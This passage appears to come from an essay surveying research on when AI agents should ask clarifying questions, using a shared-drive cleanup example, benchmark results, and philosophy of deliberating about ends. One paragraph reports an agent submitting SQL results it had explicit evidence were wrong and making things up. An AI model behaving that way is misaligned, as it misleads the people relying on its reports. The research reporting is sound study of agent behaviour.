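Suppose the agent hasn't yet looked at the log, so it gives "delete" a probability of 0.7 and "archive" 0.3. Suppose also that the company would value the possible results like this:

| Action | If the company wants "delete" | If it wants "archive" | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10 | −50 | −8 |
| Archive | 6 | 10 | 7.2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting folders that the company wanted to keep is a much worse mistake than archiving folders it wanted gone, because nobody can undo the deletion, while archiving only wastes some space.

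The expected value of deleting is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−50) = −8, and that of archiving is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 10 = 7.2. Without an answer, the agent should therefore archive, even though it thinks "delete" is more than twice as likely. With a true answer, it does the right thing in either case and can expect 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 10. The answer is worth the difference, 2.8. In general,

VOI = E[max U(a, θ)] − max E[U(a, θ)]

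where U(a, θ) is the value of action a if the intended goal is θ, the expectation is over θ, and the maximum is over actions. The agent should ask if this is more than the question costs.

Now suppose the archive is full. Without an answer, the agent's best choice is to do nothing, which is worth 0. With an answer, it deletes if the company wants that and otherwise does nothing, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. If interrupting the user subtracts 4 from that value, the agent should ask when the archive is full but not when it has room. A safe default like archiving, which is acceptable whichever goal the company has, lowers the value of asking. Designers can spare users some questions by adding safe defaults, such as a recycle bin that keeps deleted folders for a month.

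The value of asking also depends on the probabilities. Let p be the probability of "delete", with archiving possible again. Archiving is the better guess up to p = 0.9375, and the answer is worth 4p in that range. Above it, deleting is the better guess and the answer is worth 60(1 − p). The value peaks at 3.75, when the agent is almost 94% sure what the company wants. At p = 0.5, where the agent is least sure, the answer is worth only 2. A rule such as "ask when confidence is below 80%" would therefore have the agent ask at the wrong times, because the value of asking depends on how close the agent is to changing its plan.

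The stated goal doesn't contain the numbers in the table, so they must come from another source. An answer from the user has no value to a planner whose only goal is free ≥ 200.

The downsides of asking a question are no easier to estimate. *LHAW* lists three: the person has to switch attention, the work waits for a reply, and too many questions erode trust. Pu and colleagues left it to later research to measure these on the same scale as the benefits. In most experiments, the agent simply has to judge when to ask.

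### Noticing that something is missing

The formula helps only an agent that knows what it is unsure about. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice gaps at all. The benchmark, released in April, has 300 tasks. Half are software repairs, and half are questions that the agent answers by querying a database in SQL.

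Annotators built three to five gaps, or "blockers", into each task, for a total of 1,131. Of these, 42% leave out a necessary fact, as when a request to count "quick pit stops" doesn't define quick. Another 36% are ambiguous, such as a reference to countries in the Middle East, and 22% are contradictory. The researchers dropped any task that their reference models could pass more than 5% of the time without help, so guessing rarely works.

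The agent can put questions to a simulated colleague. If a question targets one of the gaps, the colleague supplies the missing fact, and otherwise replies only "irrelevant question". The main score, Ask-F1, combines two quantities:

```
precision = relevant questions / all questions asked
recall    = gaps resolved / all gaps in the task

Ask-F1    = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

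An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so it scores 14.5%. In the table below, an agent passes a task if at least one of three runs succeeds.

| Model and type of task | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, SQL | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
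| GPT-5.4, SQL | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQL | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, SQL | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

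The drop looks steep partly because an agent has to close every gap to pass. If Claude had an independent 61% chance of closing each of four gaps, it would close all four in about 14% of runs and succeed in at least one of three runs on about 36% of tasks, close to the observed 39.3%. Still, the agents missed many gaps. The two GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task, although tasks had nearly four gaps on average.

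Agents sometimes noticed a gap but didn't act on it. A judging model examined 20 failed SQL runs in which the colleague was available throughout, but Claude pursued the wrong objective or made something up. In eight of them, Claude had explicit evidence that its result was wrong and submitted it anyway.

In a further test on the SQL tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and its documentation, but only 11% when it had just the instructions and the simulated colleague. The drop was smallest for contradictions, since many of them were visible in the instructions. The agent discovered most of the other gaps only by working with the data, for example when it found a table with seven different ratings and had to choose one. It could not have learned that those ratings existed by thinking harder about the request.

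The April results are already out of date. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 79.7 on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77.3 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3. These scores appear to be percentages of tasks passed, and the best model in the original comparison passed 24%. The two sets of results aren't strictly comparable, because Claude Opus 4.6 scored 24 in the paper and 38.3 on the leaderboard. Even so, the top leaderboard score is about twice Opus 4.6's score there. Newer models didn't always score higher. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did well on complete tasks and badly on incomplete ones in AM-Bench, scored 32.3, while the older GPT-5.5 scored 39.7.

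The software around the model also matters. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran these tasks in commercial coding harnesses in May. With default settings, GPT-5.5 in Codex passed 7% and Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code passed 3%. When the researchers added a custom tool for asking questions and told the agent that it must ask or it would fail, Codex rose to 53%, and its questions per attempt rose from 0.5 to 4.7. Claude Code never got above 15% with any set of instructions, though it responded better to a rule that forbade it to infer answers from existing code.

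Some of the harnesses discouraged or blocked questions once the agent had moved from planning to implementation. That design is unfortunate if most gaps appear during the work.

### Asking about the facts that matter

Every gap in HiL-Bench is worth asking about, but ordinary requests also leave out many details that make no difference, so an agent has to work out which missing details matter. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, November 2026) measures this with a benchmark called Ask2Decide. Its 43 planning tasks include routing vans and drawing up rosters for nurses. The agent receives a short request and incomplete records, while an operator, played by a person or a language model, has the facts missing from the records.

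A solver, which is a program that computes the best plan, determines what each hidden fact is worth. It gives a plan a loss of 0 if the plan is optimal and 1 if nobody could carry it out. A plan that is feasible but not optimal gets a loss equal to the fraction by which it falls short, up to 1. The regret of a hidden fact h is then

Δ(h) = min over plans x of max{loss of x without h, loss of x with h}

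If the regret is zero, the same plan is best whether or not h holds, so asking about h can't help. Unlike the value of information, this measure uses the worse of the two cases and needs no probabilities.

In one task, two vehicles give people door-to-door rides. The records list Vehicle 1's return deadline as 11:40, but it actually has to be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan. Vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40, which sounds just as important but doesn't change the best plan. Tang and colleagues call such a harmless fact a "twin" and included 95 twins as a control. An agent that asks indiscriminately should uncover twins as often as facts that matter.

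Bad news doesn't always help a planner decide what to do. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit but doesn't change the best blend, while the true price of maltose does change it.

The value of a fact also depends on what the agent already knows. In the task with the two vehicles, a limit of 25 minutes per ride has a regret of zero on its own, but 0.141 once the agent knows the other hidden facts. On the shared drive, if the agent only has to free 200 GB in as few steps as possible, archiving Projects and deleting Video is optimal whether or not Exports must stay, so asking about Exports is worthless. Once the agent learns that no folder may disappear, it can only succeed by archiving both Projects and Exports, so whether Exports must stay determines whether the task is possible.

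Tang and colleagues tested four models with a simulated operator. When the agent had all the facts from the start, its first plan was impossible to carry out in 5% to 28% of tasks, depending on the model. When it had to ask, the results were much worse:

| Model | Questions per task | First plan impossible | Facts that matter, uncovered | Twins uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% |
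| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% |

The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the twins. Each figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so this slight preference for the facts that mattered is uncertain. The preference disappeared on the 17 larger tasks that the solver could finish, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and uncovered 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the twins.

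These were recent models, and some of them do reasonably well on HiL-Bench. GLM-5.3 Flash scores 56.3 on Scale Labs' leaderboard, yet it hardly asked anything in Ask2Decide. A likely reason is that the agent in HiL-Bench runs into an undefined term or a conflict as it works, whereas the records in Ask2Decide look complete. For example, nothing about a listed return time of 11:40 suggests that today's return time is 10:00. The agents in AM-Bench likewise asked least when the request left out a rule.

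An agent could use planning to find the right questions to ask. For each entry in the records, it could compute whether its plan would change if that entry were wrong. Tang and colleagues suggest using the solver to rank questions this way. The search could show that it is worth asking when vehicle 1 has to be back, though it couldn't find the answer.

The tests were harder than a normal conversation because the operator answered only questions about specific objects. An agent that asked "has anything changed today?" got no answer. A real dispatcher would probably mention at least one of the changes.

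### How people answer

Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the operator, in 79 sessions on 22 of the tasks. The participants had notes containing the hidden facts and answered an agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Their replies were about a third shorter than those of an operator simulated by a language model with a simple prompt. The two differed most when replying to a wrong plan. People rejected the plan or hinted at a problem without stating the fact needed to correct it in 43% of these replies, compared with 7% for the simulated operator.

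Most research on clarification relies on simulated users, and a simulated user that explains every rejection lets an agent repair its plan without having asked a good question. The effect on scores was mixed. The agent's first plan was impossible in 32.9% of sessions with people and 48.5% of those with the simulated operator, but after up to two revisions, the final plan was impossible in 7.6% and 6.1% of sessions, respectively.

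The researchers used the sessions to build a more realistic simulated operator, which withheld the correcting fact 48% of the time. The main comparison above uses this operator. They also ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 24 tasks with both simulated operators. Its first plan was impossible in 14 tasks with one operator and 16 with the other, but in only one or two when the operator gave all the facts at the start. The choice of operator therefore matters much less than whether the agent has the facts.

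The participants weren't experts in routing or nursing, and an expert might volunteer more information. But the participants had every relevant fact written down in front of them, which a busy manager does not.

### How often to ask, and when

In *LHAW*, Pu and colleagues removed information from existing tasks to make 285 incomplete versions, then tested agents with and without a simulated user they could question. On 100 tasks that use online tools, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 47% without the user and 78% with it. GPT-5.2 improved about as much, from 42% to 74%, but asked about 1.7 questions per run to Claude's 0.8. On software repairs, Gemini 3 Flash never asked, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs and gained nothing. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs, and its pass rate rose from 69% to 91%. Asking more often therefore brought little extra benefit on the online-tool tasks but a large one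 on the software repairs. All these models date from 2025.

The researchers also varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user. When the instructions described someone sitting beside the agent and waiting for its questions, it asked 266 questions in 300 runs, and the user's answers raised its average progress on the tasks by 25.6 percentage points. When they described a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. It got about two thirds of the benefit with fewer than half as many questions, so it had some sense of which ones mattered most. The user was only described as busy, so the experiment doesn't show whether the other 142 questions would have been worth a real executive's time.

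Timing matters too, because an answer can't undo what the agent has already done. Gulati and colleagues express this as a bound:

VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t))

Here C(t) is the share of the agent's actions up to time t that depended on the missing information. If the agent has already deleted the Video folder, telling it that the company wanted to keep every folder helps little.

The researchers tested this on 84 of the incomplete tasks from *LHAW*, in more than 6,000 runs. Instead of letting the agents ask questions, they supplied the missing information after a set fraction of the number of actions that the complete task normally takes. The table shows the share of tasks with online tools that an agent passed in at least one of three runs.

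| What was missing | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | From the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Input, such as which file to use | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

Information about the goal was worth almost as much 10% of the way through a task as at the start, but had lost most of its value by 30%. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so 10% means after the first or second action. Information about inputs lost its value more slowly, perhaps because agents can find some files by looking around. The exact shape of the decline is uncertain because there were only 5 to 28 combinations of task and model for each kind of missing information.

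The figures from Gulati and colleagues don't fully support their conclusion that any clarification after the halfway point is worse than none. Agents given a missing goal 90% of the way through did about as well as they would have without it. On software repairs with a missing constraint, agents passed 0.56 of the tasks without it, 0.81 if they learned it at 10%, and still 0.68 if they learned it at 90%. Agents can often change wrong code after they have written it, unlike an email they have already sent.

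In 300 further sessions of simulated office work, the agents could ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. On average, the first question came 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and halfway through for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is much too late to ask about a gap in the goal.

These results are compatible with the finding that agents need to explore before they notice gaps, as long as the agent explores without committing itself. On the shared drive, inspect(f) changes nothing that the company cares about, so the agent can look into all three folders, learn that Video holds the only copy of its footage, and ask before it deletes anything. The agent has a reason to make these inspections because they help it ask a well-informed question, but a planner that only minimises steps would skip them.

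### Training agents to ask

Ordinary training rewards an agent for finishing tasks, so it rewards a lucky guess as much as a good question. Several groups have tried rewarding the questions instead. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, on 120 tasks of each type. The model received 0.3 for a question that targeted a gap, lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one, and received a bonus at the end for the share of gaps it had found. Even without the bonus, asking a question raises the expected reward if the question has more than a one in four chance of being relevant.

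On 30 held-out tasks of each type, the trained model's precision, recall and pass rate all improved. Training on database questions also helped with software repairs, and vice versa. This suggests that the model learned something general about when it lacks information, though 30 tasks of each type is a small test. The reward also depends on a list of the gaps that annotators wrote by hand.

In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reward a question for its effect on the agent's choice. In their example, an agent is choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers reveals something about the user but doesn't help the agent choose, whereas asking whether the user has to arrive by a certain time does.

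To measure this, their method takes a conversation at some point and continues it several times in two ways. In some continuations the agent first asks a particular question, and in the others it carries on as it normally would, which may include asking something later. The user's hidden goal is the same in all of them. The value of the question is

average result after asking − average result after carrying on

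A small additional model, the controller, learns to predict this difference. During use, the controller has the agent ask the question with the highest predicted value, if that value is above zero. The agent also learns from the same continuations. As it gets better at using answers, or at managing without them, the value of a question changes, so the researchers keep remeasuring it during training.

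With Qwen3-4B, a very small model, *CLEAT* had the best average score in all ten settings tested. Its largest lead over the strongest alternative was 13.2 percentage points, on a travel-planning test. It led by 6.5 points on a test of judging whether a request is underspecified. Even with the controller removed after training, the agent did better than the original model.

The user also has to be able to answer the question. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed some of the information from reports of software faults, which cut an agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. Details of the error, such as its message, seemed to matter most to success, more than a description of what the software should do instead, though the margins of error overlap. In fault repair, missing facts may therefore hurt more than missing information about the goal. People can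 usually report which web address appears in an error message, but few could describe the internal state of a cache manager.

An 8-billion-parameter model was rewarded for asking questions that were both relevant and answerable. An agent given its questions and a simulated user's answers solved 36.8% of the tasks, the same as with questions from GPT-5, a much larger model. The small model asked 3.0 questions per task, 41% fewer than GPT-5's 5.1. All the questions came before the work began, so this approach can't catch gaps that show up only later.

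Knowing when to stop asking seems to be harder to learn. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), training raised the share of hidden details that models recovered from simulated users by 37.6 to 57.7 percentage points. But the trained models stopped too early when they could decide how many questions to ask. Training with impatient users gave no clear advantage in tests with impatient users.

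All these methods need practice users whose goals the trainer already knows, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a question had led to a better result.

### When asking doesn't settle the goal

The calculation at the start assumed the manager answers correctly. Suppose the manager picks the wrong option one time in ten, perhaps because the manager is guessing what the finance team needs. If the agent acts on the answer, its expected value is 7.92, so the question is worth 0.72 instead of 2.8. If the manager is wrong more than about 13% of the time, the question is worth nothing, because archiving is the agent's best choice whatever the answer. Unreliable answers reduce the value of asking most when the agent has a safe default, as it does here. When the archive is full, a question answered wrongly one time in ten is still worth 4.8.

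Answers can also be true but incomplete. Suppose the agent proposes to archive Projects and Exports, and the manager replies only "no, not like that", as people often did in Ask2Decide. The manager may have wanted the folders deleted, or may want Exports to stay on the drive. The agent now knows that its plan is wrong but not how to correct it, so it has to ask again or guess.

Sometimes users sincerely ask for the wrong thing. *XYBench* (Wiggers, 2026) describes a benchmark of more than 8,000 questions that rest on a misconception. In one, somebody wants to thicken frosting because it won't stay on their cupcakes, but the real problem is that the cupcakes haven't cooled enough. If an assistant asked how thick the frosting should be, it would get an honest answer that didn't help. Likewise, the manager of the shared drive could answer every question about which folders can be removed, but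 the agent wouldn't learn that the space is for new footage, and that a larger drive would be better, unless it asked what the space is for.

An agent can judge whether a question is worth asking only if it has considered the possibility that the question is about. If every goal on its list allows it to move Exports, it will calculate that it gains nothing by asking whether it may do so. This is again the problem of a prior of zero, and asking the user solves it only if the agent also asks broader questions, such as who else uses the drive.

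The agent may never ask the finance team, whom its plan affects most, because they aren't the user. Other agents run overnight, or in a harness that doesn't let them ask questions, so they have to choose between a safe default and leaving the work undone. If the manager hasn't decided whether the old projects are worth keeping, a question may prompt the manager to think about it, but the manager can't answer it yet.

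## Goals that become definite only through reasoning and work

Suppose the agent asks how long the company wants to keep finished projects, and the manager truthfully replies that nobody has ever decided. Staff kept some folders for years and deleted others within a month, mostly depending on who was short of space. The agent can't find a rule by reading more logs or repeating the question, because no rule exists. Asking again may only push the manager into naming a number.

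Goal inference and clarification usually treat the intended goal as existing before the agent starts work. An agent that assigns probabilities to "keep for three years" and "keep for seven years" assumes that one of them is already right. If the company is undecided, those probabilities can at best forecast what it will decide, and the decision may depend on what the agent asks and shows. The formula for the value of information has the same problem. If the manager comes up with an answer only when asked, the formula still counts it as the discovery of an existing fact.

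Someone has to settle the goal. Hume gave reason only a secondary role in doing so, but several later philosophers argue that people can reason their way from a vague end to a definite one.

### What would count as a well-kept drive

The title of Aurel Kolnai's 1962 paper, "Deliberation Is of Ends", contradicts Aristotle's remark that we deliberate only about means. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* cites Kolnai and Bernard Williams for the view that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. The shared drive shows the appeal of this view, though it sounds extreme. Freeing 200 GB is mostly arithmetic, but once the agent has listed the ways to do it, the company still has to decide whether the finance team's convenience matters more than the old projects, which is a question about ends.

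Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, argues that Aristotle's view was less restrictive than his famous remark suggests. Aristotle wrote of deliberating about what is "toward the end", and Wiggins finds two meanings in the phrase. It can mean something that brings about an end that is already specific, as a cloak covers the body when one is cold or a drug relieves pain. It can also mean a constituent of the end, something whose existence counts as achieving the end in whole or in part. On this reading, Aristotle thought that finding and specifying the end was partly an intellectual problem, which calls for practical wisdom.

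The company may want a well-kept drive without a definite idea of what that would be. Deleting duplicates would be a means to it, whereas being able to find last year's contracts in a minute would be part of what a well-kept drive is. A manager who realises the second point knows better what she wants.

Millgram (2008), in *Specificationism*, gives the example of Aramis, a transport system in which a passenger would sit down, enter a destination and travel there without changes or stops. French government bodies and their main contractor invested about half a billion francs in it in the 1970s and 1980s. This description of the system isn't definite enough for anyone to ask suppliers to bid on a part, so the designers have to finish deciding what they want before they can look for means of getting it.

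Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, doubts that this kind of thinking is deliberation about the end itself. A man can consider whether to wear a maroon tie without considering whether to wear a suit. Likewise, the manager could settle every detail of a well-kept drive without asking whether one is worth the trouble. The objection is right about whether an end is worth having, but it has less force when the end is vague, because "wear a suit" is already definite enough to act on and "build Aramis" isn't.

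### Making an end fit the others

Henry Richardson has worked out the most detailed account of how people make ends more definite. Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, presents specification as an alternative both to deducing an action from a rule and to looking for means. Furlan (2024), in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, sets out the definition. Take an original norm E and a more detailed norm S, and read both strictly, without exceptions. S specifies E if

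1. everything that satisfies S also satisfies E,
2. S adds content, such as when, how, by whom or by what means, and
3. the added clauses are relevant to E.

Let E be the goal "keep finished projects after delivery". Both "keep finished projects in the archive for seven years after delivery" and "keep finished projects on the drive for one year after delivery" specify E. "Delete projects on delivery" does not, because it fails the first condition, and neither does "keep finished projects for seven years and repaint the office", because it fails the third.

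For a planner, the first condition means that the goal states of S must be a subset of those of E. A program can often check this, but one year and seven years both pass the check.

Richardson's dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), argues that to avoid an arbitrary choice, a person should specify an end in the way that gives the best fit among all their ends. Trained perception of the situation helps by making the person aware of ends that bear on the choice.

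Suppose the company also wants to help clients who come back for old footage, stay within its storage budget, and keep personal data no longer than necessary. If finished work adds 50 GB a year and the archive has room for 150 GB, it can hold three years of work, while a seven-year rule would need 350 GB. If clients rarely ask for footage after two years, a three-year rule fits these goals well. Opening an old folder may also remind the manager of a goal she had overlooked, for example if it contains an interview with somebody who has since asked the company to erase it.

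Richardson anticipates the objection that people may deliberate about ends without doing so rationally. A strong version of this objection rests on a premise from the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* explains. Sidgwick's "principle of superior validity" holds that a person can rationally resolve a conflict between two considerations only by appealing to a third that is more general and more firmly warranted. If this is true, resolving any conflict between ends rationally requires a higher principle, and a single principle has to stand at the top. The manager then couldn't rationally trade storage costs against clients' requests without some common measure of both.

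Furlan similarly argues that specification is open to the charge of arbitrariness that Richardson made against weighing principles by intuition. When two principles conflict, someone who specifies them has to change one more than the other and needs a reason for that choice. There are also many ways to specify the same principle, so people need a method for comparing them. Furlan thinks defenders of specification could answer these points but haven't yet done so fully.

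According to Garver's review of *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, Richardson replies that Sidgwick conflated two properties of principles, being general and overriding other principles, which vary independently. Some of people's firmest convictions are quite concrete. The manager may be surer that nobody should destroy the only copy of a client's footage than of any general theory of record keeping, and can use that conviction to correct the theory. The reasoning ends when the deliberator "declares closure", which doesn't require reaching a supreme principle.

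This answer seems to rebut the claim that choosing an end without a supreme principle is no better than tossing a coin. Fit with other ends can rule out a seven-year rule, and the manager can explain why. But it often leaves several specifications possible. A two-year rule would free 50 GB of the archive for other uses and disappoint a few more clients, and fit alone doesn't determine how many disappointed clients 50 GB is worth. The result also depends on which ends the company starts with. In the examples in a later chapter, *Ultimate ends* (Richardson, 1994), the deliberators begin with roughly Aristotelian or liberal commitments, and Richardson acknowledges that this raises a suspicion of circularity.

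A planner can also judge a possible goal by how well it fits with its other goals, if somebody supplies those other goals. Quintin Pope similarly describes an agent as using some of its values to judge the others.

Reasoning can also replace an end instead of making it more specific. In one of Garver's examples, somebody sets out to become a doctor, but law school appeals to them more as they learn what being a doctor involves. Going to law school isn't a way of becoming a doctor, so it doesn't specify the original end.

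### Ends that people achieve by acquiring other ends

Schmidtz describes a different way for people to choose ends rationally. It uses only reasoning about means, which makes it especially relevant to planners.

In Schmidtz's example, a teenager called Kate doesn't know what she wants to do with her life, but she wants a career. She decides to become a surgeon and in time comes to value surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls the goal of settling on a career a "maieutic" end, from the Greek for midwifery, because a person achieves it by coming to have other ends.

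Schmidtz argues that Kate can pursue surgery as an end, not only as a means to having a career, because the reasons for choosing an end can differ from the reasons for pursuing it. Kate chose surgery to settle on a career, and once she had settled, that goal gave her nothing further to do. Someone who wants to run for their health has no reason to run if they stop caring about health, but Kate's reasons for practising surgery don't depend on her still wanting to choose a career. Similarly, Schmidtz may have cultivated a love of writing because it would help him get an academic job, but he could still love writing after he retires.

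If goals can become definite through reasoning and work, a planner could in principle acquire a final goal by planning. For example, a planner with the goal "the company has a rule for how long to keep files" would choose a rule as a step in its plan. But any rule achieves that goal, so a planner that minimises effort might choose "zero days" because it is definite and easy to administer.

Schmidtz recognizes that a maieutic end doesn't determine which end to choose, since any career would satisfy Kate's wish to settle on one. He therefore adds the broader end of finding things to live for, which people can achieve to varying degrees, and ends that people simply have, such as survival and being good at what they do. Kate enjoys playing jazz guitar, but her friends can't stand to hear it, so the guitar could never give her the sense of competence that medicine does. Schmidtz compares such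 considerations to the advice to buy low and sell high, which describes success but not how to achieve it.

Schmidtz also tries to avoid leaving any end unjustified. People begin with a bare instinct to survive. Finding things to live for strengthens their will to survive, and survival becomes valuable as a means to pursuing those things, so every end in the circle has a reason behind it. He compares the starting point to a launching pad, which is meant to be left behind.

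A circle of money and films gave the company no reason to want either. Schmidtz's circle is more persuasive because its links are claims about human psychology that could be false, and because people come to care about its ends for their own sake. But he agrees that the process needs some given desire to start it, and he claims only that choosing a final end can be rational, not that the end itself is. A planner given a maieutic end could therefore settle on a final goal that nobody had specified, using standards it was given to judge the candidates.

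His account also helps answer the arbitrariness objection. If nothing ranks Kate's alternatives, at some point the best she can do is pick one and hope to grow into it. The same happens when people choose ordinary means to an end. Bob wants a car and finds no best one, but eventually going without a car is clearly worse than buying any of the good ones. The company is in Bob's position if two years and three years seem equally good while the drive keeps filling up. Either choice is reasonable, but an agent would be mistaken to treat the result as something the company had wanted all along.

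### Wicked problems and ill-structured problems

Architects and policymakers have faced unfinished goals for much longer than developers of software agents have. Two papers from 1973 reached very different conclusions about how to handle them.

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber's *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* deals with planning by people, in fields such as housing, crime and roads. They called the problems in these fields "wicked", meaning resistant to solution. To describe the problem of poverty, somebody has to say whether it comes from low wages, poor schooling, bad health or something else, and each diagnosis already points to a remedy. Rittel and Webber concluded that formulating a wicked problem is the problem. They also said that wicked problems have no stopping rule, and that people stop when they run out of time, money or patience. Attempted solutions have lasting consequences,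 so a city can't build a motorway just to see whether it works.

Herbert Simon was more hopeful in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*. His main example was an architect designing a house. The architect starts with a few requests from the client and no definite test for a finished design. But the architect knows from experience that a house needs a floor plan, a structure and heating, and can turn each into a problem definite enough to solve. The partial design then brings further requirements to mind. At any moment, the architect is working on something well structured, although the whole project isn't. Simon thought a computer could work this way too, if it had a large memory and retrieved the right part of it at the right time. He warned that solving the parts separately could lead a designer to neglect how they interact.

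In Simon's account, a planner can still solve each definite problem while another process proposes the next one. A language-model agent already works somewhat like this, and could break "sort out the old files" into finding duplicates, estimating growth and drafting a rule. The new requirements come from what the model learned in training or from the client, not from the search for plans.

Rittel and Webber argued that nobody can write a goal for a wicked problem that everyone affected would accept as complete, and that a planner therefore has no final test to apply. They saw planning as an argument in which the people involved gradually form a picture of both the problem and the solution. A planner could still contribute proposals for people to argue about, but it couldn't tell them when they had finished.

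Choosing a small company's rule for old files is much more like designing the house in Simon's example than like solving poverty. Few people have a stake in the rule, and they can change it next year. They can't undo a deletion, however, so until the rule is settled the agent should favour archiving, which leaves more of the decision to the company.

### Preferences that depend on the question

Even people who seem to know what they want may be working it out as they answer. In experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971, people compared pairs of bets with similar expected winnings, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other with a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. A person with a fixed ranking of the two bets should rank them the same way both times. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested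 that people focus on the size of the prize when they set a price, but give more weight to the chance of winning when they choose.

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic concluded from this and much related work that people often construct a preference when asked for one. The manager might say she would rather keep Projects than Video, but offer to pay more per month to store Video. An agent that asked only one of these questions would record a clear preference and never learn that the other question would elicit the opposite one.

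The construction of preferences has limits, though. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) asked students whether they would buy various products at a price formed from the last two digits of their social security numbers, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with higher digits offered substantially more, but whatever their digits, students tended to offer more for a rare wine than for an average one. If irrelevant details can likewise change the manager's numbers without changing the order of the manager's preferences, the agent can rely on "final versions matter more than drafts" with more confidence than on "seven years".

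The economist Charles Plott proposed a rival interpretation in the 1990s, the discovered preference hypothesis. On this view, people have consistent underlying preferences but need practice and feedback before their choices reflect them, so inconsistent answers to unfamiliar questions are early mistakes. Both accounts give an agent reason to distrust a user's first answer to a question the user has never considered. They differ on whether better questions would eventually lead to a single right answer.

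### Changing the criteria after seeing results

Seeing results can also change what people ask for. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shreya Shankar and colleagues (2024) studied nine practitioners who used a tool for checking language model outputs. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading helped them work out their criteria. Some criteria depended on the particular outputs they saw. Shankar and colleagues called this "criteria drift".

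Nine people are enough to show that this happens but not how often, and the models of that time are long obsolete. Better models might surprise their users less often, but drift probably won't disappear, because however good the model is, users can't list a requirement about a fault they have never imagined.

Software engineers describe much the same thing in their own work. Brooker (2026) writes that a software project very rarely starts with all its requirements known, and that discovering them is more often one of the purposes of development. Developers usually do this by showing work to users and responding to their reactions. Brooker faults the strict "waterfall" method for fixing the requirements first instead of discovering them during development, and sees the Agile movement, which works in short cycles, mainly as a response to top-down design no longer working for complex software.

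For the shared drive, this suggests that the agent should show the manager a draft before asking for a rule. It could list the folders that a three-year rule would remove this month. If one holds the film that won the company its biggest client, the manager may realise that age was a poor criterion and that some work is worth keeping permanently.

Most benchmarks for asking questions can't measure whether an agent helps someone form a better goal. HiL-Bench, Ask2Decide and LHAW all fix the correct answers beforehand, so they test only whether an agent can extract a goal that is already set.

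### Showing which wishes conflict

A planner can help people form a goal by working out which of their wishes can't all come true. Suppose that staff have suggested five wishes for the shared drive:

- The drive has at least 200 GB free.
- Exports stays on the drive.
- Video stays on the drive.
- Nobody deletes Projects.
- Nobody deletes Video.

These wishes contain two conflicts. The company can't have the free space with both Exports and Video on the drive, because moving Projects alone frees only 90 GB. It also can't have the free space, keep Exports on the drive and avoid deleting either of the other folders, because the archive can't hold both. To resolve both conflicts, the company has to give up one of the following:

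| What the company gives up | What it can then do | Free space |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 GB target | Archive Projects | 170 GB |
| Exports on the drive | Archive Projects and Exports | 210 GB |
| Video on the drive, and the whole of Projects | Archive Video, delete Projects | 240 GB |
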